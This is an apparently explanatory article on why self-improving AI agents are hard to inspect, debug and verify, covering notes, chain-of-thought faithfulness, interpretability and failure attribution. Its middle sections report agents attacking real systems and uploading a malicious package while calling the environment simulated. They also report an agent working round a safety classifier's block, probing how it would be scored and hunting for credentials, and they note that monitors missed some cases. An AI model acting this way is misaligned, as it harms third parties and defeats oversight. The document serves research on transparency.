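# Black-box agent architectures: why agents that claim to learn are hard to inspect, verify and debug

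## What is a self-improving agent, and in what sense is it a black box?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. Given a task, it chooses an action, such as running a database query or editing a file, reads the result, and repeats until the task ends. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". Many developers now describe their agents as self-improving, meaning that the agent keeps something from its past work and does later work better because of it.

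Engineers call a system a black box when they can observe its inputs and outputs but not how it turns one into the other. Self-improving agents fit that description for several separate reasons.

In the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) represent an agent at time $t$ as a pair, $\mathcal{A}_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t)$. $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to a text. $\Sigma$ stands for the scaffold, which is everything around the model that makes it an agent: its instructions, its memory, its tools and the code that runs the loop. Some developers, including OpenAI, call the scaffold a "harness". Each time the scaffold calls the model, the model takes in a text, returns a text and retains nothing of the exchange.

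### One turn of the loop

Suppose a company gives its staff an agent that answers questions about the sales database, and an employee asks for the average price of a kettle in last month's online orders.

The scaffold first assembles the context, which is the text the model receives at one step and its only information besides what its weights hold. The context contains general instructions, a description of each tool, any notes from earlier runs, and the employee's question. The model outputs a request for a query. It can't run the query itself, so the scaffold runs it, gets back the number 4250, and adds the request and the number to the context. The scaffold then calls the model again with the longer text. The model may now output another request or write a reply to the employee, and a reply ends the turn.

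Commercial agents follow the same steps with more material. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes these steps for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Before the user's message, Codex inserts the model's base instructions, the tool definitions, a message about which folders the agent may write to, instructions from the user's own files, and the current directory. One turn can involve hundreds of tool calls. Codex sends the whole conversation with every call to the model, normally adding new text after the old context and leaving the old context unchanged, so the text keeps growing. Past a certain length, Codex compacts the conversation by replacing it with a shorter list of items. The trace of a run is the ordered record of what the model received and returned, each tool call, and each result.

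In the kettle example, a price of 4250 looks high, so the agent looks up the table's description, finds that the column holds cents, and correctly reports $42.50. It also saves the note "prices are stored in cents" for next time. That is true of the online orders table, but the wholesale invoices table holds dollars. A week later, a manager asks for the average price on last month's wholesale invoices, and the query returns 3100. With the note in its context, the agent divides by a hundred and reports $31 instead of $3,100. The answer looks normal to anyone who doesn't know that wholesale customers buy by the pallet.

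### What can change between runs

The note belongs to the agent's learned state, meaning whatever persists from past runs and can change later ones.

Notes are the simplest kind. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts each session with a fresh context and loads the user's written instructions, along with notes that Claude wrote for itself based on the user's corrections and preferences. Claude decides what to note, and in some sessions it writes nothing. The scaffold initially loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, whichever comes first, and the agent opens more detailed files when it needs them. Anthropic's documentation describes both the instructions and the notes as context, not enforced configuration. A note therefore makes a behaviour more likely but doesn't guarantee it, so the note about cents could well spoil some wholesale answers but not others.

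A skill is longer. It is a saved procedure for a class of tasks, with the steps in order, the commands that work and the known pitfalls. Hermes Agent, from the AI lab Nous Research, writes a skill after it works out a procedure with several steps, finds a way past an error, or receives a correction from a user. According to Nous Research's *Skills System*, the agent creates and edits skills without asking anyone by default, including during a background review after a turn. Users can switch on an approval step.

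Prompts can change too. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an agent whose weights stay fixed while the system rewrites its own memory, skills, helper agents and system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context). A separate model call, the Refiner, rereads the raw record of play and makes many of the edits. The skills are Python routines, so the agent adds working code to its scaffold. Karten's group ran it on 25 games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that hides each game's rules from the player, and 62% of the actions came from saved routines. Some research agents go further and alter the program that runs the loop.

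The remaining part of an agent that can change is its weights. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor retrains its coding model from use. Cursor collects users' responses to the current version, converts them into rewards, adjusts the weights and tests the result. The cycle takes about five hours, so a programmer may use a different model in the evening than she did in the morning.

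The idea is a few years older than these products. In 2023, the research system Reflexion had an agent write reflections on its errors to use on its next attempt, and Voyager built up a library of skills while playing Minecraft. Agents in 2026 learn this way during ordinary work for users, saving notes and skills as files that carry over between sessions. Composer's weights are also updated based on users' reactions.

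Learning within a single conversation is different because it is lost when the conversation ends, unless the agent saves it. If the manager replies "wholesale prices are in dollars", the correction enters the context and the agent will probably get the next wholesale question right in that conversation. Ren and colleagues make this distinction by separating the configuration $(\theta, \Sigma)$ from a temporary execution state, $X_t$, which the system typically discards or resets after a task. Continual Harness is a borderline case, since it makes its edits during one long run and carries them from level to level of the same game.

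For Ren and colleagues, self-improvement means a lasting change to the configuration that the agent's own activity brings about. In simplified form they write

$$\mathcal{A}_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}_{1:t}, \mathcal{E}),$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is a signal from running the agent, such as a result, a critique or a proposed edit, and $\mathcal{U}$ is the rule that uses the signal to commit a change. Nothing in the formula requires the new configuration to do better than the old one. The note about cents satisfies it perfectly.

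*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires the model to repeatedly enhance its own capabilities without continuous human supervision. This definition is the useful one because it makes "self-improving" a claim that could turn out to be false. Watching an agent write notes does not show whether it meets the definition. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* describes the product as an agent that "gets more capable the longer it runs", but gives no measurement to support this.

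### Three kinds of opacity

Someone who wants to know why the manager got $31 can run into three different obstacles.

One opaque part of the agent is the model's computation. The model turns the context into a reply through a calculation over billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why it applied a note about one table to a different table. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer such calculations and have traced some behaviours to particular circuits inside models. But Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Features to Actions* that this work still concentrates on a single step of inference, while an agent's run has many.

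The number of steps would make an agent hard to debug even if each step were legible. *NormCode* (2025), which proposes a language for auditable AI plans, gives the example of a ten-step chain in which step 7 produces something unexpected and the developers can't easily determine what information that step had received. Chaduvula and colleagues tested SHAP and LIME, two standard methods for scoring how much each feature of an input contributed to a prediction. On an ordinary classification task, the methods ranked the features consistently, with a rank correlation of 0.86. On two agent benchmarks, TAU-bench Airline and AssistantBench, the methods could indicate which general behaviours went along with success, but they could not reliably identify which constraint the agent had violated in a particular failed run.

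A better method was to have a language model read each complete trace, without knowing how the run had ended, and mark violations against a list. Inconsistent state tracking, where the agent loses track of the current situation, appeared 2.7 times as often in failed runs. This is a correlation, and a language model did the marking, so the figure doesn't establish that losing track caused the failures. It does suggest examining the whole sequence of steps when looking for the cause of a failure.

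Learned state extends the sequence of steps behind an answer across multiple runs. The manager's wrong answer began a week earlier, in somebody else's session, with a correct answer about kettles. The trace of the manager's session contains the note but may not show where it came from. Similarly, when Continual Harness replays a saved routine, the reasoning behind the action may be hundreds of steps back.

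The last obstacle is that the owner may withhold parts of the system. OpenAI publishes the code of Codex's scaffold, so anyone can read how it builds a context. But in Bolin's example, the model's reasoning reaches the user's machine as a short summary and an encrypted block, which Codex sends back to OpenAI's servers with the next call. Compaction produces another encrypted item, which carries the model's understanding of the conversation so far. A user can therefore have a complete copy of what Codex sent and received but be unable to read some of it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 widely used agents and examines, among other things, how much their developers disclose.

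Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of opacity in an earlier, widely used list: deliberate secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the opacity that comes from the nature and scale of machine-learning algorithms. The list leaves out the opacity of an agent's long sequence of dependent steps because Burrell was writing about classifiers, such as spam filters and credit scores, which give one output for one input.

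A company can end secrecy by publishing, but publishing the weights would not make them legible. Publishing also would not help a developer who never recorded what each call to the model contained. In the database example, the decisive item is a short, plain English sentence in the notes file. If the company can open that file, neither secrecy nor the weights prevents it from reading the sentence. But it has no record connecting that sentence to an answer the agent gave a week later.

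### Inspecting, debugging and verifying

People who ask for transparency in agents want different things from it. In *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 early adopters at one large technology organisation, all of whom both built and used multi-agent systems. Some saw transparency as debugging, others as reproducibility, auditing, visualization or setting boundaries. The sample is too small and narrow to show how common each view is.

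Inspecting an agent means finding out what it contained and what it did, including which notes it had, what was in its context, and which tools it called. Debugging it means finding the cause of a wrong result and changing the agent so that it gets the result right. Verifying it means determining whether a general claim about it is true, for instance that it answers more questions correctly than it did a month ago.

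Suppose an analyst at the company inspects the agent by opening its notes file, where she reads "prices are stored in cents". She works with online orders all day, and the note matches everything she knows, so she closes the file without realizing that the note she just read in full is the faulty part.

A colleague who knows the wholesale table then debugs the agent. Starting from the manager's complaint, he finds the division by a hundred, traces it to the note and deletes the note. The agent now answers the wholesale question correctly. But it may tell the next person who asks about kettles that one costs $4,250, because it no longer has the note and might not look up the table's description again. That would be a regression, which means that a change has left the system unable to do a task it could do before. Rewriting the note to name the online orders table would have been a better repair,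 though he would have to try questions about both tables to be sure.

The company could also verify that the agent had improved, or had not, without inspecting or debugging it. It could prepare a hundred questions, work out the answers by hand, and ask the agent each question with and without its notes. If the agent did clearly and repeatedly worse with the notes, the company would have good evidence that note-taking had not improved it on questions of that kind. Nobody would need to read the notes for this test, but the result would not show which note to fix.

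*Auditable Agents* (2026), a position paper, similarly divides a defensible audit of an agent after deployment into five conditions: action recoverability, lifecycle coverage, policy checkability, responsibility attribution and evidence integrity. It requires all five, so a perfect record of the agent's actions would not be enough, because it would meet only one.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine, a theoretical design from 2003 that Ren and colleagues include in their history, describes an ideal form of verification. The machine would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite would increase its expected future reward. Current products rely on much weaker checks. Cursor tests each new version of Composer before releasing it, while Hermes, by default, can save a new skill without human approval.

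## Why does a full record of a run not explain the agent's decisions?

Suppose the company with the sales database had kept a complete trace of the manager's session. An analyst reading it would see the note about cents in the context, the query result of 3100, and the answer of $31, but she wouldn't know why the agent had divided by a hundred.

The model may have divided because it applied the note, because $3,100 looked too high for a price, or because a lot of the database code in its training data stores money in cents. We can't tell which from the trace, because it records only what went into the model and what came out, and these explanations differ only about what happened in between. More thorough logging wouldn't help, since this trace already contains every input and output.

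### Running the agent again

The analyst can get more evidence by changing the input. She could restore the session to the moment before the reply, delete the note, and run the model again. She would need to run it many times both with and without the note, because a model can give different replies to the same context.

Say the model makes the error in 60% of attempts with the note and in 15% without it. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, analyse results of this sort with a quantity from epidemiology, the excess fraction:

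$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

Here $p_1$ is the error rate with the note and $p_0$ the rate without it, which gives $R = 0.75$. At least three quarters of the errors made with the note were caused at least partly by it, provided that other causes of the error are no more common when the note is present. But the analyst can't tell from this calculation whether the manager's own answer is one of those errors. Bürger and colleagues therefore draw conclusions only about large sets of replies.

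A database query is easy to rerun, but it is much harder to return an agent to an earlier state after it has spent a day changing files and sending messages.

When an agent can be rerun, the reruns can show that its trace is misleading. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined cases in which its Claude models broke into real third-party systems during hacking exercises. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. One unreleased research model spent a long time checking whether the internet it could reach was real, wrongly concluded that it was on a replica, and went ahead with an attack. Later it recognised its mistake and stopped at once. But when Anthropic restarted the model from points in the same transcript, it carried on attacking in most of the reruns. Someone who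 read only the original trace would have wrongly expected the model to stop once it learned the harm was real.

### The reasoning a model writes down

Leading models write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they reply or call a tool. This text is the natural place to look for the reasons behind an agent's decisions. Anthropic looked there first and drew a conclusion that it later withdrew.

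In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed the package, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to get into a security vendor's database. Throughout, the model repeatedly described the environment as a simulation in its reasoning. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated.

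By September, Anthropic had tested that explanation. Its researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before. The researchers also showed individual tool results, without the preceding context, to fresh copies of the model, which were much more likely to judge that the results came from a real system. In several places in its original reasoning, the model had noted that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated.

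The model did stop when the evidence was unambiguous, so the stated belief may have had some influence. Anthropic now thinks Mythos 5 interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue the task. The company also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. METR, an evaluation organisation, has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

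Questioning the model afterwards didn't settle the matter because its answers were inconsistent. It admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

### How often the reasoning mentions what mattered

Researchers call written reasoning faithful when it reflects the computation that produced the answer. They can't observe that computation directly, so they usually add something that could influence the answer. A model answers a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as "I think the answer is A". If the hint changes the answer to A, the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

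In a well-known 2025 version of this test at Anthropic, Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models often acknowledged the hint in fewer than 20% of the cases where they had used it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites this result alongside newer measurements, including Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), which tested 12 open-weight models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and training method predicted a model's score better than size did. The studies used different models, so the higher figures don't establish that reasoning is becoming more complete.

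A saved note reaches the model as a line of text in the context, just as a hint does. The manager's agent could therefore have relied on the note without mentioning it. Models might well mention notes at a different rate than hints, since a model has no obvious reason to leave out an instruction it is supposed to follow.

Tests that use hints catch only some failures. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) matches tests to the ways reasoning can mislead. A hint can expose a model that picks an answer and then writes a justification for it. Another model may need the extra computation that writing allows, even though the words don't describe that computation. To detect this, researchers damage or delete parts of the reasoning and check whether the answer gets worse in the way a reader of the text would expect. A model could also hide information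 in its choice of words. If the model performs worse when researchers reword the reasoning without changing its meaning, its performance depended partly on the exact wording.

Davies and Bearman checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed up to mid-October 2026 and found that none had reported a full set of these tests.

Training can make the problem worse. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* describes a 2026 experiment with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to earn more reward. Rewarding only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points, although accuracy did not fall. An agent that learns this way could keep passing its tests while its reasoning became a less reliable guide to its actions.

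OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a second model monitored Astra, one of the strongest current models, and answered questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a planted change had affected its answer. The monitor did substantially better when it could read Astra's reasoning than when it saw only actions and final outputs. But Astra's reasoning was less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths. Much of the difference arose because Astra wrote less, sometimes nothing or almost nothing. On a set of health questions involving a patient's opinion, the planted change shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent rationale. Yet Astra's final answers on that set cited the change more often than Sol's did.

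### When a task is too hard to do without writing

In 2025, Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind responded to the hint experiments by arguing that the model could have answered without writing anything, so its written reasoning could have been a justification composed afterwards. They also argued that if a task is too hard to do without written steps, the steps that matter have to appear in the text.

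The evidence for this is fairly good. According to Bürger and colleagues, monitors could read the reasoning perfectly or almost perfectly in both of the earlier sets of experiments where it was demonstrably necessary. OpenAI's results also support this, because monitoring generally improved as the reasoning grew longer, and much of Astra's disadvantage disappeared at greater lengths. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company has seen no evidence of Astra hiding its reasoning in ordinary, unrelated text, although Astra controls what it writes better than Sol does.

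Bürger and colleagues then looked for failures in cases where the reasoning was necessary. In their main experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, diagnosed thyroid conditions from 22 facts about each patient, with ten possible answers. They counted the reasoning as necessary only if the model gave the correct diagnosis less than 1% of the time when it had to answer immediately. They then removed one fact at a time, sampled many new answers, and calculated $R$ as above. They used another model to label whether the reasoning had used each fact or only repeated it from the prompt, and its labels matched the researchers' own about 93–95% of the time.

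The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and a field called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. In its reasoning, the model almost never cited either as grounds for the diagnosis. Without that reasoning, it almost never reached the same diagnosis, so it could not have been justifying one it already had.

Most of the influence of these facts evidently passed through the reasoning, in text that didn't acknowledge it. The researchers tested another possible explanation, that the model needed to write out some other part of the problem, such as a unit conversion, and took the patient's sex into account separately at the end. They generated reasoning without the fact, then inserted the fact at the point where the model had settled on an answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field.

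So the reply needs narrowing. Bürger and colleagues suggest that a model's reasoning will reveal a factor if the model must devote many consecutive steps to that factor in particular. Emmons and colleagues probably tested this kind of case. The experiments by Bürger and colleagues covered only harmless tasks and models of at most 31 billion parameters, and they assume that any fact with a sizeable effect should count as a reason worth mentioning.

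The reply is least reassuring for the manager's question, because a model can divide 3100 by 100 without writing anything down. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's statement that the set of tasks Astra can complete with no written reasoning "is greatly expanded".

### What disappears before anyone reads the trace

The researchers in these experiments could usually read the raw reasoning, but a Codex user gets a short summary and an encrypted block. If the note is missing from the summary, the user can't tell whether it was also missing from the reasoning.

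Developers have reasons to withhold the full text of a model's reasoning. As Davies and Bearman explain, competitors could train their own models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer omits. Even the full text may be hard to follow. When OpenAI published excerpts of reasoning from one case of misbehaving agents, it added plain-language "translations".

The scaffold also removes material, usually to keep the context from filling up. When a Claude Code session gets long, the scaffold has the model summarise the history, and the agent continues with the summary and the five files it accessed most recently. The summary should keep design decisions and unresolved bugs but drop redundant tool results. Anthropic warns that summarising too aggressively can lose details that only later turn out to matter.

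The manager's agent could have looked up the wholesale table early in a long session and learned that it held dollars, only for compaction to drop this fact. When the question about wholesale prices came, only the note about cents would have been left. Someone reading the full history would see the correct information and conclude that the model had ignored it, while the last context alone would not show that the agent had ever had it. To understand the error, an investigator needs both the full history and the exact text the model had at that step.

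A simpler technique deletes old tool calls and their results without summarising them. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a test with 100 turns of web search, in which this technique cut the number of tokens (the word fragments that models process) by 84% and let agents finish tasks that would otherwise have exceeded their context limit. Few developers would give up these benefits to make their traces easier to read.

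Sub-agents, which are helper agents with their own contexts, cause a similar loss. A sub-agent may use tens of thousands of tokens on a search and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, which the main agent acts on. If the sub-agent misread a document, the main agent receives the misreading as a finding, and the evidence against it is in a separate trace, which may not have been kept.

A complete, uncompressed trace may be too long for people to read. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. The company first used an agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that included a fourth incident. Its second search scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and passed 9.2 million to Claude for review. At that scale, models do nearly all of the reading.

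Those readers can make the same mistake that people made in July. Anthropic tested new monitors that review the written reasoning after a run. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated, but they caught the other incidents. A separate set of live monitors, designed to block actions as they happen, reliably caught the Mythos 5 behaviour.

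### Looking inside the model

As a model processes a text, it produces intermediate numbers called activations. Because these lie between the input and the output, they could in principle distinguish explanations that fit the same trace.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview has some of the most detailed work of this kind on agents. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into "features", many of which respond to a recognisable concept. They used these features to search transcripts from the model's training. In one transcript, a feature for "strategic manipulation" was active while the agent looked through the file system for information on how its task would be scored.

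In another case, a safety classifier stopped the agent from putting a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The agent agreed that the block was right, but then planned to leave the setting out of the script and add a comment telling the user to set it at launch. Features related to evasion and secrecy were active as it wrote this, although neither concept appeared in the text. Those features suggest a hidden motive, but Anthropic also used an activation verbalizer, a model trained to describe activations in words, and its descriptions presented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic interprets this as the model registering that it was getting around a check without treating this as wrong. Verbalizers can invent details, so Anthropic gives weight mainly to concepts that recur across their descriptions.

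Steering, which means altering the activations directly and watching what the agent does, provides stronger evidence. Anthropic took real coding sessions, cut them off just before a destructive action, such as deleting files that nobody had asked the agent to delete, and had the model continue from there. Pushing the activations toward "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take destructive actions more often. Pushing them toward "cautious" or "perfectionist" had the opposite effect. No one could have found these causes of the agent's decisions by reading the trace.

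The same experiments show that knowing a feature is active does not explain an agent's behavior, because the feature could be encouraging that behavior or holding it back. In one session, the agent was searching for credentials it had no permission to use. When Anthropic strengthened a feature for "unsafe and risky code", the agent often refused to continue. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, but in that case the agent never considered searching for them and worked by ordinary means.

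Most of this work examines single moments in a run, but *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) examines the whole sequence. It uses linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal states, to label each stage as tending toward success or failure. A statistical method called conformal prediction limits how often the labels are wrong. The labels might warn an operator that a run is going badly, but they wouldn't explain the decision that made it go badly.

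All of these methods require access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial agent normally lack. Even developers with full access get uncertain answers. In the Mythos 5 case, Anthropic says its interpretability analyses only "weakly suggested" that the model's statements were sometimes inconsistent with, or more confident than, its internal state. The reruns with edited evidence were more informative.

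An explanation of an agent's behaviour can also become outdated as the agent learns. When Anthropic tried to explain how training had made some of Mythos Preview's unwanted behaviours more common, it found that the effect of an individual feature often changed during training. Searching the training data for telltale phrases sometimes worked better. Cursor can retrain Composer several times a day, so an explanation based on what a feature does in one version might need retesting in the next.

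## How can one find the step at which a run went wrong?

A developer may be able to find the decision that made a run fail even without knowing why the model made it. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for identifying the component and step responsible for a failed run.

Long runs offer many places to look. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and the steps are independent, the chance that it gets all 100 steps of a run right is

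$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

Real agents depart from this figure, partly because they can recover from errors. An agent that notices and repairs nine in ten of its errors has an effective success rate of 99.9% per step and would finish about 90% of 100-step runs. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) restarted failed runs from randomly chosen steps without correcting anything. The agents, small models doing back-office work for a simulated online shop, then succeeded 27.7% of the time, even though the study had selected tasks that these agents tended to fail repeatedly.

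Errors are also correlated. If 1% of runs went wrong at every step and the rest at none, the average step would succeed 99% of the time, but so would 99% of the runs. Correlation does harm when one error leads to others. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) reviews two experiments that show this. In one, coding agents working through a series of bugs fixed 58.9% when each attempt began from a correct copy of the code, but 36.5% when it began from the code left by earlier attempts. In the other, models were given a wrong claim in a maths or logic problem. They explicitly corrected it 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or a memory than when it appeared as their own earlier thinking.

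A failed run can contain several errors, some of which the agent repaired and some of which were caused by earlier errors. Researchers have had to decide which one to call the failing step.

### The earliest fixable error and the point of no return

Suppose the company asks its database agent to delete old test orders from the orders table. At step 3 the agent reads the table's description and takes the code "T" to mean "test", when it means "telephone". At step 9 it permanently deletes every order marked T, and the company has no backup.

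Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the failing step as the earliest one whose correction would have led to success. Write $Z(\tau) = 1$ if run $\tau$ fails and $0$ if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the same run with step $t$ corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. Then, for a failed run,

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0\,\}.$$

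In the example this is step 3. Had the agent read the code correctly, it would have deleted the right orders.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for the earliest step after which failure was inevitable:

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \text{every feasible continuation after step } t \text{ fails}\,\}.$$

This is step 9. Until then the agent could have reread the description, or noticed that the "test" orders had real customers attached.

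Blaming step 3 suggests writing a clearer description of the table, while blaming step 9 suggests requiring a person's approval before any permanent deletion. A company that only rewrote the description would still have an agent that could destroy data the next time it misread something.

The definition based on inevitability fits less well when one component's job is to check another's work. If a second agent had reviewed the plan at step 7 and approved it, Chen and colleagues would assign the failure to step 7, because the reviewer missed an error it was responsible for catching. Most people would probably blame the reviewer too, but failure was not strictly inevitable at step 7, since the first agent could still have stopped at step 8.

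Many failed runs contain no step that makes success impossible before the run ends. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied 596 failed runs in which agents served simulated airline and retail customers. After each change an agent made to the database, they checked whether the correct actions could still produce the right final state. A step put the goal out of reach in only 66 runs (11.1%). The share was nearly 40% for airline tasks and about 2% for retail. In the other runs, the agent stopped or handed the customer over to a human while it could still have completed the task.

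Both definitions are limited to the steps of a single run. Applying either one to the manager's session would identify a step in that session, although the note about cents came from an earlier one.

### Having a model read the trace

In May 2025, Zhang, Yin and colleagues published Who&When, the first benchmark for automated failure attribution. It contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which several agents with different roles work on one task. An algorithm assembled most of the systems, but Microsoft's hand-built Magentic-One supplied 58 of the logs. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total marking the responsible agent and the failing step in each log, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers.

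The researchers then had GPT-4o attempt the same job in three ways:

- It read the whole log at once and named an agent and a step.
- It read the log step by step and stopped at the first step it judged to be a mistake.
- It decided which half of the log contained the mistake, then halved that half, and so on until one step remained.

Reading the whole log was best for finding the responsible agent, with 53.5% accuracy on average, while reading step by step was best for finding the exact step, with only 14.2%. On the short logs from automatically assembled systems, reading the whole log found the right step 12.5% to 13.5% of the time, less often than picking a step at random (19.1%). On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods scored close to zero.

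A reader that stops at the first mistake may stop at one the agent later repaired, and a reader that halves the log can't go back if it chooses the wrong half at the start.

Later methods do considerably better. The method in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) starts from the step where the failure became visible and traces backwards through the steps that supplied its information. It also looks for loops, where agents keep repeating an action without progress. This leaves at most four candidate steps, and a model judges which of them, if repaired, would have saved the run. The method found the exact step in 32.8% of the Magentic-One logs and 50.0% of the others. It still used GPT-4o, so the gain over 2025 came from the procedure, not a newer model.

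Much of the remaining difficulty comes from incomplete logs. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it had received. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of its cases, a developer could not reliably identify the failing step from such a log. They built another benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failed runs with complete traces. An agent that could search the full trace found the failing step 30% of the time and the responsible component 66% of the time, compared with 17% and 54% when it had only the outputs. When the agent could also rerun parts of the failed run, it found the failing step 33% of the time.

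Errors early in a run are especially hard to find. On Magentic-One's runs in TraceElephant, the method found 52% of the failing steps in the last third of the run but only 8% of those in the first third. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156 steps, and the median run continued for another 48 steps after the error. In one run, an agent planning a trip treated nightly hotel prices as totals for two nights. Later checks corrected a different sum in the budget but not the lodging cost. The paper's best method found the exact step in 24.1% of the runs.

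In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network specifically to find the step at which a run failed. It found that step in 63.3% of test runs, while general language models, which the team prompted but did not train, found it in 18% to 33%.

| Benchmark | Method | Responsible agent found | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, Magentic-One logs | Liao and colleagues | 74.1% | 32.8% |
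| Who&When, other logs | Liao and colleagues | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| TraceElephant | Chen and colleagues, with reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| LongRCA Bench | Zhang, Feng and colleagues | 51.1% | 24.1% |
| TracerTraj | Jiang and colleagues | 81.0% | 63.3% |

The rows can't be compared directly because the benchmarks use different runs, labels and models. The LongRCA result, for example, comes from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of DeepSeek's smaller models. Stronger models may also need prompting to keep searching. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 failures with a median log length of 286,000 tokens. Repeatedly prompting the model to look for evidence it hadn't yet examined raised its F1 score, which penalises both missed causes and false ones, from 0.471 to 0.608. Simply telling it to continue had almost no effect.

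An imperfect diagnosis can still be useful. The 2025 methods were usually wrong about individual steps, but all of them correctly identified which of Magentic-One's agents caused the most failures, so a developer knows where to start. *CodeTracer* (2026), a tool for coding agents, feeds its diagnosis back to the agent for another attempt. This consistently rescued failed runs within the same budget, although the tool's F1 score for locating errors was at most 48%.

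### What the labels measure

These scores measure agreement with a label that careful people often dispute. For LongRCA Bench, 22 computer science students marked the failing steps. When two of them independently annotated the same run, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of the pairs were more than 20 steps apart. Experts settled the disagreements, but a method that picks a step other than the labelled one may have found an equally good place to intervene.

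Labels can also follow a pattern that a method can exploit without analysing the run. In Naagarajan and Streif's tests, a rule that always picks the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. Where an agent had merely given up, the labelling convention put the failing step at or near the end. On the failures with a confirmed point of no return, the same rule did little better than chance. Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule of this kind. The methods they tested did not beat it on runs where the agent gave up, though several published systems clearly did on other data.

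Researchers can avoid disagreements over which step caused a failure by inserting the error themselves. The benchmark Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs made this way. Its developers took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept those that then failed, according to *ReCast* (2026). But inserting an error can leave traces that reveal where it is. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that runs of one agent, ALFAgent, contained no written reasoning after the inserted error, so picking the last step with any reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time.

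### Why a rerun can come out differently

One can test a diagnosis by correcting the suspected step, running the agent again and seeing whether it succeeds. A single success is weak evidence, because the agent might have succeeded on a second try without the correction.

One source of variation is deliberate. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the server normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours likely tokens. At temperature zero, the server always picks the most likely token, which ought to make the model's output repeatable.

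In practice, an identical request often doesn't produce an identical result, because computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition. The order of additions can therefore change a total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, $(10^{16} + 1) - 10^{16}$ comes out as 0, while $(10^{16} - 10^{16}) + 1$ comes out as 1. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of a batch can affect the order in which the chip adds numbers. The same request may therefore produce slightly different probabilities when the server is busy. This rarely matters unless two tokens are almost equally probable. In that case, the rounding difference can change which token is ranked higher, and the model continues from a different text.

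A chatbot running an unchanged model may word its answer differently from one run to the next, or even give a different answer. An agent acts on its output, so one different token can lead to a different query, a different result and a different next decision. Developers who run a model on their own machines can reduce this variation with software that always adds numbers in the same order, though it usually runs more slowly. Customers of a hosted model generally don't have that option.

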